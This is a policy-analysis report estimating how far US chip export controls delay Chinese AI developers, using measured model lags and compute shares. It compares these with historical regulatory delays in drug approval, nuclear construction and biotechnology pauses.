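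National totals also don't show how the chips are distributed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argued in 2025 that China's domestic supply was too scattered among developers and too prone to defects for frontier training. Huawei's Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% as many as the largest American data center. Smuggled chips may be even harder to use in large clusters, because Nvidia won't service them.

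It is less clear how useful rented chips are for training. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that distance shouldn't matter much for training, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. The reader's view fits the evidence better, since the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers.

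## What export controls have done to Chinese training runs

Nobody can observe when Chinese developers would have finished their models without chip controls. The evidence consists of a few reports of delayed models, mostly from anonymous insiders, and many measurements of how far Chinese models trail American ones.

### The controls since 2022

The first controls, in October 2022, covered advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and barred Americans from supporting China's advanced chip factories, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*.

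A chip ban takes roughly 9 to 12 months to affect released models, by the estimate in the previous section. The last column applies that delay to each change.

| Date | Change | When released models could first reflect it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on chips and chipmaking equipment | July to October 2023 |
| October 2023 | Ban on the H800 and similar chips | July to October 2024 |
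| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Around 2027, after stockpiles run out |
| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20, which the government relaxed that summer | January to April 2026 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for chips up to about the level of the H200 | Spring 2027 |
| November 2026 | Licenses for chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese firms | At once if a developer loses chips it is using, otherwise August to November 2027 |

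The Chinese models of 2026 therefore mostly reflect export rules from 2023 to 2025, so we can't use them to judge whether the January opening helped or how much the November rule hurts.

The January opening let Chinese firms legally buy chips much stronger than the H20, previously the best available to them, but the sales carry conditions. Tang and Tran report that sellers must certify that their exports won't materially delay American orders, and that the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. Buyers may not give unauthorized outsiders remote access to the chips, though Tang and Tran doubt that American officials could check this once the chips are in China.

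The November rule's threshold equals about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, and reports of delays at two Chinese companies appeared within a week.

### Late models and expected delays

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was behind schedule, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them partly blamed American companies' better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new chip rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

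The delay so far is a matter of weeks. The November rule can't have caused much of it, because a model due that month should have been nearly finished when the rule took effect. A first-quarter launch would come one to five months after the original target, but that delay is still a forecast.

A developer can reach a capability on time even when the product meant to deliver it is late. On November 23, Z.ai brought out GLM-5.4, which it developed from an older 750-billion-parameter model. According to the company, changes to the design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.ai may have reached much of the capability it wanted from GLM-5.5 on time.

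Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Its last major model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026, so the next one would slip from about January 2027 to mid-2027 or later. According to KIberblick, The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing K3.

The November rule doesn't by itself cut off all of Moonshot's access. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that the company is trying harder to rent computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The six extra months are therefore closer to a worst case than a best guess. Any delay Moonshot has already faced is harder to estimate in months. A person familiar with the company said that distillation safeguards had slowed its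 work, and it began distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy.

By the estimates in the previous section, rented chips make up a little over a third of Chinese developers' compute. Losing them all would delay capabilities by about 2 months if software kept improving as before, and eventually by about 4 months if experiments shrank too. A six-month delay is longer than either estimate, but Moonshot rents the chips it trains on, so it could well lose more than the average developer.

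These reports all trace back to anonymous sources cited by Reuters and The Information. Insiders know their company's schedule, but they can only guess how well the company would adapt to losing its chips. They may also prefer to blame an American rule for a model that is late for other reasons.

DeepSeek has been more open about its compute shortage. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been. The company wrote in its December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading proprietary models because its training used less compute. Neither statement includes an estimate of the delay in months.

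In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had also delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use. It is unclear how much of the delay American controls caused. They made Nvidia chips scarce, but Beijing's wish for a domestic alternative also played a part.

Tencent's statements suggest that a large stockpile can postpone the effect of export controls. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train a few more generations of models. That November, Tencent said it would spend less than planned for the year because the supply of AI chips was limited, but it didn't say the shortage had delayed a model. Tencent now also rents chips in Japan, so the November rule could affect it sooner than a ban on buying chips would.

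### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the American frontier. CAISI scored 35 models on 16 benchmarks and combined the results much as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does. The American model that performed most like DeepSeek's was GPT-5, released about 8 months earlier.

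In DeepSeek's results, V4 performed as well as models only about two months old. Most of the difference between this figure and CAISI's comes from the choice of tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 both scored over 90% on three mathematics benchmarks, within a few points of each other. On a semi-private test of abstract reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 63% and V4 46%. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and V4 44%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's.

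The gap looked smaller two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from the previous December, a lag of about 6 months. In cybersecurity, the lag was only about 4 months.

Kimi K3 shows how much the estimated lag can vary for a single model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website). K3 therefore had no lag on those tests, even though OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol only seven days earlier, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous writer scaling01.

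Government evaluators found a wide gap in cybersecurity the same month. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's code, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense if American models refuse to give the answers Moonshot would need to copy, but GLM-5.2's relatively small lag in cybersecurity doesn't fit this explanation.

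Other evaluators compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. When a model's weights become public, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since the first proprietary model that scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index became public. By this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3, with no new release, it was 93 days behind.

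A model's lag is therefore shortest on the day it is released. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind on release. If Moonshot published its weights on July 27, as planned, K3 was about 195 days behind just before K3.1 Pro came out. Its lag averaged almost five months over those 100 days. K3's weights came out 11 days after customers could first use the model, so counting from its launch would have given a lag of 84 days.

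Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) found, using the ECI, that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three in a similar analysis in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and at one doubling every 5.5 months, that gap takes log₂ 1.74 × 5.5 months to close. Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity.

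| Evaluator | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, on the ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models, on the ECI | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months, or 4 in cybersecurity |
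| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, on task length | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Open and closed models, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | 93 days |

Score differences are a poor substitute for these dates. The four-month gap that Edwards and Emberson found corresponds to 8 ECI points, but at the frontier's trend of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about 7 months. The two estimates can differ because the frontier advances in jumps. Suppose a closed model scores 150 in January and another scores 160 in May. An open model that scores 150 in June is five months behind by date, but its 10-point deficit equals almost nine months of progress at the trend rate.

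Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret, because converting them into months requires knowing how fast scores on that scale rise. Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap between the two countries as "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), and put the American lead at 2.7% in March. A month later, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and found an eight-month lag.

### Why the lag is not the delay

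American developers were ahead of Chinese developers before the controls could have had much effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, five months after the first rule and at least four months before that rule could have affected a finished Chinese model. Some of the Chinese lag since then probably comes from the same American advantages in money, experience and talent that produced the early lead, and would exist without any controls.

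Distillation and published research, by contrast, shorten the lag. Constantin reports that in September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. A developer that gets part of its training data through distillation can stay close to the frontier even if a chip shortage considerably slows its own research.

Suppose a Chinese developer would trail by 5 months without controls or distillation. Controls add 4 months and distillation removes 3, so evaluators measure a lag of 6 months. American companies then improve their safeguards, so distillation removes only 1 month and the lag rises to 8. If a new chip rule took effect in the same month, analysts could easily credit it with the extra 2 months, even if it had done nothing yet. A similar mistake could happen with the two Chinese companies in November 2026, since both now face better safeguards and tighter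 chip rules.

A model can lag behind the frontier for reasons other than export controls. The controls don't limit how many chips Amazon can buy, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, according to Raschka. That is almost three months more than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. But this doesn't show that the controls are harmless to Moonshot, because other American companies keep their strongest models closed and Ergo is far behind the best that American developers can make.

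Changes in the lag over time are just as hard to interpret. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents. It finds that in each new period, open models took half as long as in the one before to match the period's first closed model. The government was tightening controls for much of this time, but the shrinking lag is weak evidence that the controls failed. The open model in the first period was Llama 2, from the American company Meta, so part of the trend compares an American follower with later Chinese ones. Copying has also become easier since distillation became common.

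### What a better comparison would need

A convincing estimate would compare developers that lost different amounts of compute but were otherwise in similar positions. The November rule may allow such a comparison between Moonshot, which rents computing power abroad for training, and Z.ai, which has partly switched on its own data center using Chinese chips. Both face the same American safeguards against distillation.

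Suppose Moonshot's average lag grows from 3 months to 8 over the next year, while Z.ai's grows from 6 to 8. The safeguards and anything else that affects both companies equally would account for 2 months of Moonshot's increase. The other 3 months would be an estimate of the delay caused by its greater dependence on rented chips. An evaluator should measure the lag with tests that neither company has seen, and should use the average over the year rather than the lag on release day. The evaluator would also need to know how much compute each company lost and how much it replaced from other sources.

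Even this would probably understate the rule's effect, because one of Reuters' sources expects it to delay Z.ai too. Moonshot also publishes its weights, and the companies can learn from each other, so Z.ai may lose a source of ideas if Moonshot falls behind. With only two companies, one failed training run could matter more than the rule.

### Bounding the delay

The measured lag is an upper limit on the delay caused by the controls, assuming Chinese developers would not have overtaken American ones without the controls. At best, they would have been level, so the controls can't have delayed them by more than their current lag, which is between 3 and 8 months for 2026, depending on the evaluator. If Chinese developers would have taken the lead, the delay is longer than the lag.

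The controls may also have sped up American developers, because chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to its other customers. Any such speed-up increases China's lag without delaying a Chinese model.

Compute gives a second estimate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The next table lists estimates of how much sooner Chinese developers would have reached their present capabilities with more compute. These use the earlier conversions, which assume that compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency 3.5-fold.

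| Compute without controls, relative to actual compute | Delay if software progress is unaffected | Eventual delay if experiments shrink too |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.8 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 times | 3.2 months | 6 months |
| 2.5 times | 4.2 months | 7.9 months |
| 7.2 times (equal to the United States) | 9 months | 17 months |

The last row surely overstates what the controls did, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway. Nvidia's sales before the controls may be a better guide. The company said in 2023 that China had historically provided 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. If China had received about that share of the world's compute without the controls, it would have had 2 to 2.5 times the 10% it did receive. Counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad raises their current share to about 14%, which reduces the multiple to roughly 1.4 to 1.8.

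This suggests a delay of about 2 to 8 months, similar to the limit from the measured lag. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because the calculation assumes rather than shows that losing chips delays models, and nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have spent on chips without the controls. Still, the controls have probably not put Chinese developers years behind, and if compute matters as much as most models of AI progress assume, the delay is probably longer than a few weeks.

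With a seventh of America's compute, Chinese developers should be 9 to 17 months behind the frontier by these conversions, but most of the recent measurements put them 3 to 8 months behind. Distillation, published research and better use of chips could all account for the difference.

### Whether China can make up the lost months

Supporters of the controls can point to the companies' own accounts. DeepSeek has said that chips are its main constraint, and insiders expect Moonshot to take twice as long between major models if it loses the chips it rents. Tang and Tran argue that H200 sales would help Chinese firms overcome a shortage that limits their training of frontier models. Chinese companies also need chips to serve customers or run many agents, so the controls could restrict how widely China uses AI even when its best models are only a few months behind. A wider lead would also let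 American developers slow down more without losing it.

Opponents answer that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient and drives them toward domestic chips. The International Center for Law & Economics cites DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly needed far less compute than American companies typically use, and the advanced Chinese-made processors in Huawei's phones. Z.ai's claim that its 750-billion-parameter model performs like one several times larger fits the same argument. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts interviewed after the November rule expected it to reduce access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

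Efficiency gains can reduce the delay, but they are unlikely to put Chinese developers ahead. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and weights, so American companies can apply the same improvements to several times as many chips. Some of the apparent efficiency may also come from distillation, which lets the follower avoid repeating computation that the leader has already done.

The argument about domestic chips assumes that China's factories will eventually supply more computing power than the country would have had from imports and domestic production together without the controls. Faster growth at Huawei is not enough by itself to make up the lost months.

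Huawei makes less than 4% as much as Nvidia. If China would have bought 20% of Nvidia's output without the controls, Huawei is replacing at most a fifth of the missing imports. If those imports would have grown 2.5-fold a year, Huawei would take almost nine years to match them by tripling its output every year, or a little over two years by increasing it fivefold every year. Subtracting the chips that Huawei would have made without the controls would lengthen both periods. Fivefold growth looks unlikely before 2030, given Huawei's shortages of memory and equipment.

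Tang and Tran see no sign that China's push toward domestic chips weakened after the January opening, which is evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which controls were the main reason for the push. Beijing attached conditions to some imports and reportedly cautioned companies against buying foreign chips unless they had to. Opponents of the controls could reply that the damage was done by 2022, and that no Chinese official will now trust American suppliers to remain available. If so, lifting the controls wouldn't undo the harm, and keeping them wouldn't add much to it.

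The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the effect of export controls depends mainly on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, China won't have time to replace the missing chips, and the controls could preserve an American advantage. If it takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient in chips first, and the controls would have cost American companies revenue while speeding up the independence they were meant to prevent.

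## Regulatory delay in medicines, nuclear power and biotechnology

Export controls on AI chips are four years old, but other industries have much longer records of regulatory delay. Reference-class estimation uses the delays that comparable rules caused in the past as a first estimate for a new rule, then adjusts for known differences.

Suppose five comparable review requirements delayed products by 2, 4, 7, 12 and 30 months. The median delay is 7 months and the mean is 11. A forecaster who starts from the median might lower the estimate to 5 months if the new agency will have more reviewers per application than the old ones did. The five delays are measurements, but choosing those requirements and lowering the estimate from 7 to 5 are judgments.

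Medicines provide the best evidence, because countries tightened their rules at different times and researchers know when each drug went on sale.

### The American drug lag

Under a 1938 law, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe, and they could sell it unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected it within 60 days. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. These also required companies to prove that a drug worked and to submit a plan before testing it on people, and they ended automatic approval after 60 days. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) reports that the average approval time rose from about 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, though the data are crude.

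Those 20 extra months cover only the FDA's review of drugs it went on to approve, not the time companies spent on additional tests or the drugs they gave up on. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the whole effect by using market trends from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) gives the result as a fall from 41 new drugs a year to 16. At the lower rate, companies need about 2.6 years to introduce as many drugs as they would otherwise have introduced in one, a slowdown factor of 2.6.

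Grabowski and colleagues objected that Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments. Companies may also have been running out of easy discoveries, and advances in toxicology had made testing more expensive regardless of the law. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors. Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that the number of venturesome drugs under study would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". It would be similarly hard to isolate the effect of an AI rule passed after an accident, because the accident would probably make developers more careful anyway.

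One way to separate these causes is to compare the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same shortage of easy discoveries and the same fear of another thalidomide, but looser rules. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 and didn't require formal proof that they worked until 1971. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), compared when 180 new drugs reached the American and British markets between 1962 and 1971.

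| Where companies sold the drug by the end of 1971 | Number of drugs | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries, Britain first | 43 | 2.8 years |
| Both countries, United States first | 25 | 2.4 years |
| Both countries, same year | 14 | 0 |
| Britain only | 77 | 3.3 years so far |
| United States only | 21 | 3.2 years so far |

The 2.8-year lag in this table covers only drugs that reached Britain first. Across all 82 drugs sold in both countries, Britain's leads add up to 120 years and the American leads to 59, so the average American lag was 61/82 years, or about 9 months. This average excludes drugs still sold in only one country. If each of those had arrived in the other country at the end of 1971, the average lag for all 180 drugs would be about 17 months. Many would have arrived later, and companies may never have wanted to sell some of them there.

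The United States lagged behind many countries, not only Britain. It was the 56th country to get the asthma drug cromolyn sodium and the 51st to get rifampin, a treatment for tuberculosis. It approved lithium for manic-depressive illness only a year after Britain did, but was still the 50th country to do so.

Grabowski and colleagues compared how each country changed over time, because comparing two countries at one time can't show whether they already differed before the rule. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the threefold fall reflects causes common to both countries, American regulation accounts for the remaining factor of about two. Their regressions put this factor at 1.8 to 2.3, well below Peltzman's 2.6 but still large. After Britain tightened its rules in 1971,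 its research productivity fell by 58%, compared with 26% in the United States over the same period, as one would expect if regulation was a major cause.

The gap between Britain and the United States lasted for decades. *The drug lag* (1989) found that between 1977 and 1987, 114 drugs were introduced first in Britain and 41 first in the United States. The average lag was 1.9 years in both halves of the last decade it studied. Britain's lead ranged from 0.8 years for drugs against infections to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs, so even within one industry and under one agency, the average is a poor estimate of the delay for any particular product.

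### Faster review after 1992

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting performance goals on its reviews. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020) reports that review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one year in 2017. By 2018, the fees paid about 80% of the salaries of staff reviewing new drugs. The FDA also accepted less evidence, so hiring doesn't explain all of the improvement. The share of new drugs with at least two pivotal trials (the main tests of whether a drug works) fell from 81% in 1995–97 to 53% in 2015–17.

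Review became more than two years shorter, but the time from the start of human testing to approval stayed at about eight years, so the testing stage must have become more than two years longer. An evaluator who looked only at the review would have found a large speed-up, even though patients waited just as long.

Fees alone didn't guarantee faster decisions. A 1984 law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on a generic drug, which is a copy of a drug whose patent has expired. Mulligan reports that companies began paying fees for these reviews in 2012, but the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015, seven times the legal limit. Mulligan suggests that few people opposed faster approval of new drugs, while faster approval of generics takes money from the companies that sell the original drugs. Monthly approvals of generics rose from 54 to 73 after a new commissioner and a new law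 made competition a priority in 2017.

AI review could face a similar conflict, because a company with a model already on sale benefits when its competitors wait a long time for review. A 30-day deadline in an AI law would therefore be weak evidence that reviews will take 30 days, unless the law also specifies what happens when the agency misses it.

### Nuclear construction times

Nuclear power has seen much longer delays, but researchers disagree about how much of the delay regulation caused. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, builders needed 40 to 60 months for the American plants they finished in the 1960s. For reactors of the same types, construction commonly lasted 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s, an increase of about ten years between the midpoints of the two ranges.

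During the 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set increasingly specific standards for steps such as placing concrete and testing steel reinforcement, and began stationing inspectors at construction sites. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it widely used its power to order design changes at plants already under construction. Pielke considers this power the largest single regulatory cause of rising costs after the accident. The median cost of plants under construction at the time was 2.8 times that of earlier plants.

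*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) extended the comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose far more in the United States than elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell continuously. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of the paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. This makes regulation a more plausible cause of the American increases but doesn't prove it, because South Korea also differed in having a single utility that designed, built and ran all its reactors.

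In *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler disputed the original paper's analysis, and other critics argued that its methodological choices undermined the conclusion. One of these choices, comparing "overnight" costs, matters especially for estimates of delay. Overnight costs are what a plant would cost if builders could finish it in a night, so they leave out the interest that a utility pays during construction and miss much of the cost of taking longer.

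*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering services and supervision. The cost of the reactor containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The paper attributes roughly 30% of that increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site, another 30% to redesign and other research and development, and most of the rest to declining performance at construction sites. Workers at the time were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because poor management left crews waiting for tools and materials or getting in one another's way.

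If construction times followed the same pattern, on-site safety interference would explain about 3 of the 10 extra years. This is only an illustration, because the containment building makes up 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, and Eash-Gates and colleagues measured dollars rather than months. Their categories also overlap, since companies redesigned plants partly to meet safety goals, and constant rule changes may have hurt morale and planning. Counting those indirect effects could reasonably put regulation's share well above 30%.

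Economic conditions changed too. *The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization* (Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues, 2016) found that builders finish reactors sooner when growth is faster, incomes are higher and oil is more expensive. Construction times rose in Western countries but stayed comparatively short and stable in East Asia, so countries can evidently regulate nuclear power without adding ten years to every plant. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022), which reports this difference, argues that the powers of local governments partly explain it.

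### Pauses in biotechnology

Some cases in biotechnology are closer to an AI pause, because governments and scientists stopped certain activities outright. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about inserting genes from animal viruses. Other genetic research continued. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions.

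The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into formal guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and required containment for others according to their risk. They bound researchers with NIH funding, while private companies followed them voluntarily.

Researchers racing to make human insulin in bacteria adapted to the guidelines. In 1978, a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England to meet the containment requirements. The start-up Genentech and its partners succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines didn't restrict in the same way. Any delay to human insulin was therefore shorter than the delay to the Harvard team, which may have been months.

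The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998, without a formal legal basis. In June 1999, several governments said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and tracing. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a type of sweet corn for import. During the halt, farmers could still grow crops approved earlier, as some in Spain did, and Europe kept importing modified soybeans. Development continued elsewhere, and the area planted with modified crops worldwide nearly tripled between 1998 and 2004.

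In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Surveillance of natural viruses and most vaccine research continued, and NIH later exempted some of the projects it had halted. The pause ended in December 2017, but the riskiest projects then had to pass a new federal review, so some laboratories were delayed for longer than the pause itself.

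| Case | Stage delayed | Length | Geographic reach | Method of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug rules of 1962 | Human testing and approval | Net lag of 9 to 17 months for drugs of 1962–71 | United States, with some effect on Britain | Comparison with Britain |
| US nuclear rules of the 1970s | Construction | About 10 years per plant, from all causes | United States | Before and after, with cost models to divide the causes |
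| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Research | 7 months | Worldwide, voluntary | Dates of the moratorium |
| NIH guidelines of 1976 | Research | Unknown | Researchers with NIH funding | Individual projects |
| EU halt on new crops | Approval | 5 years and 7 months | European Union | Dates of the halt |
| Gain-of-function pause | Research | 3 years and 2 months | Research with US government funding | Dates of the pause |

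The lengths of the three pauses are exact because they are how long the restrictions lasted, not how long they delayed milestones. A seven-month moratorium delays a discovery by seven months only if the forbidden experiments were on the quickest route to it and researchers couldn't do useful preparation in the meantime. The moratorium worked because scientists in most countries observed it, but this also makes its effect hard to evaluate, since there was no unrestricted group to compare them with.

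### Limits on research and limits on products

The recombinant DNA moratorium and the gain-of-function pause most resemble limits on AI training, because they stopped researchers from creating something dangerous. But both restricted experiments based on their content, while a training cap restricts any run above a certain amount of compute, whatever its purpose. A cap is therefore broader and easier to check. The biological pauses also depended on scientists' cooperation or on control of public funding. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, so a government can't pause it by withholding grants.

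The EU's halt on crops and the FDA's approval process are closer to limits on AI products. A seed company could keep breeding new crops during the halt, just as an AI company can keep training models during a pre-release review. The resemblance is weaker for drugs because, since 1962, an American company has had to submit its plans before testing a drug on people, and a drug that fails the tests never reaches the final review. The closest AI equivalent would be a rule requiring approval before a company used a new model internally.

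Regulators can also approve a product for some uses and not others. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol for a few minor uses several years before it approved it for angina in 1973, and it still hadn't approved it for high blood pressure in 1975. An analyst who recorded only when propranolol went on sale would have missed most of the delay. The same would be true of an AI model that a regulator allowed for customer service but not for AI research.

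Nuclear construction is similar to building data centers, though not much like training AI. It also suggests that the timing of a rule change may matter as much as what the rule requires. Developers can plan for a safety requirement they know about in advance, but one introduced halfway through a large training run could force them to start again.

### Carrying the figures over to AI

All these cases are famous, which biases the list, because people study rules that caused long, visible delays and rarely study those that changed nothing. Suppose ten rules resemble a proposed AI measure. Six delayed their industries by less than a month and nobody studied them, three caused two-year delays, and one permanently ended a technology. A forecaster who used only the three measured delays would predict two years, but the median for all ten is under a month.

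The data on each industry also leave out cases, usually the most delayed ones. Approval times cover only drugs that won approval, and construction times cover only completed plants. The owners of the V.C. Summer project in South Carolina abandoned two reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion, so average construction times exclude them. Similarly, the EU's halt is usually said to have ended with the approval of an imported food, but European farmers waited until 2010 for permission to grow another new modified crop.

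The ten-year figure is especially misleading for AI because the date of an AI milestone depends on the fastest developer. Once one developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. A country that wants a hundred reactors has to build each one, so the typical construction time matters. The Breakthrough Institute points out that St. Lucie 2, a Florida reactor under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, took only six years. Construction times for the fastest 1960s plants started at 40 months, so comparing the fast plants from each period gives a delay of about 32 months, roughly a quarter of the difference between typical plants.

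AI also develops much faster than either industry, so a regulatory delay can be converted to AI as either the same share of development time or the same number of months. A drug review of just under a year is at most an eighth of the eight years from first human tests to approval. For an AI model that takes a year to develop, the same share would be about six weeks, while the same number of months would nearly double the total time.

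How to convert these delays to AI depends on what causes them. Drug trials take months or years to show whether a drug works, while evaluators can run many tests of an AI model within days, which is a reason to scale the delay down. But generic drugs don't need new trials of safety and effectiveness, and they still waited a median of 42 months in 2015. Delays caused by an understaffed agency wouldn't shrink just because AI can be tested quickly. An AI company that produced a major model every six months would have seven generations waiting in a 42-month queue.

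Governments probably wouldn't tolerate a long queue of AI models awaiting review, and would add staff, weaken reviews or grant exemptions. As Mulligan notes, the FDA sped up its approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, when the harm from waiting was obvious. A new agency's first reviews therefore seem likely to take longer than six weeks, though delays of several years seem implausible. We can't tell from the drug record where in that range the delay would settle.

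Competition between countries affects both the size of a delay and efforts to measure it. British patients could get many drugs while Americans waited, but American drug rules also affected the supply of new drugs in Britain. US companies had usually launched their drugs at home first, and during the 1960s the number of American discoveries reaching the British market fell sharply. In the following years, the companies increasingly launched in Britain first or skipped the American market. The EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops had much less effect on American farmers, whose suppliers had a large market at home.

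The country with the leading companies can delay products elsewhere, at least until those companies change where they launch. Comparing countries can therefore understate a rule's effect. If an American rule delays a product by 24 months at home and 10 months in Britain, the measured lag is only 14 months. Comparisons of American AI developers with Chinese ones that learn from their models have the same weakness.

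## Delaying release and use compared with delaying frontier training

Like a drug review, a pre-release review of an AI model would delay a product that already exists. To estimate how much delay it would produce, we need three dates for the same capability: when a model with it first exists inside a company, when the company releases that model, and when people use it widely.

The third date requires a threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. These are guesses, based partly on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most of them.

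The next table uses invented dates for a capability that would be released two months after it first exists and would reach wide use two years after that.

| Measure | Exists | Released | Widely used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2028 | March 2028 | March 2030 |
| Review that adds 30 days before release | January 2028 | April 2028 | April 2030 |
| Training cap that delays the capability six months | July 2028 | September 2028 | September 2030 |
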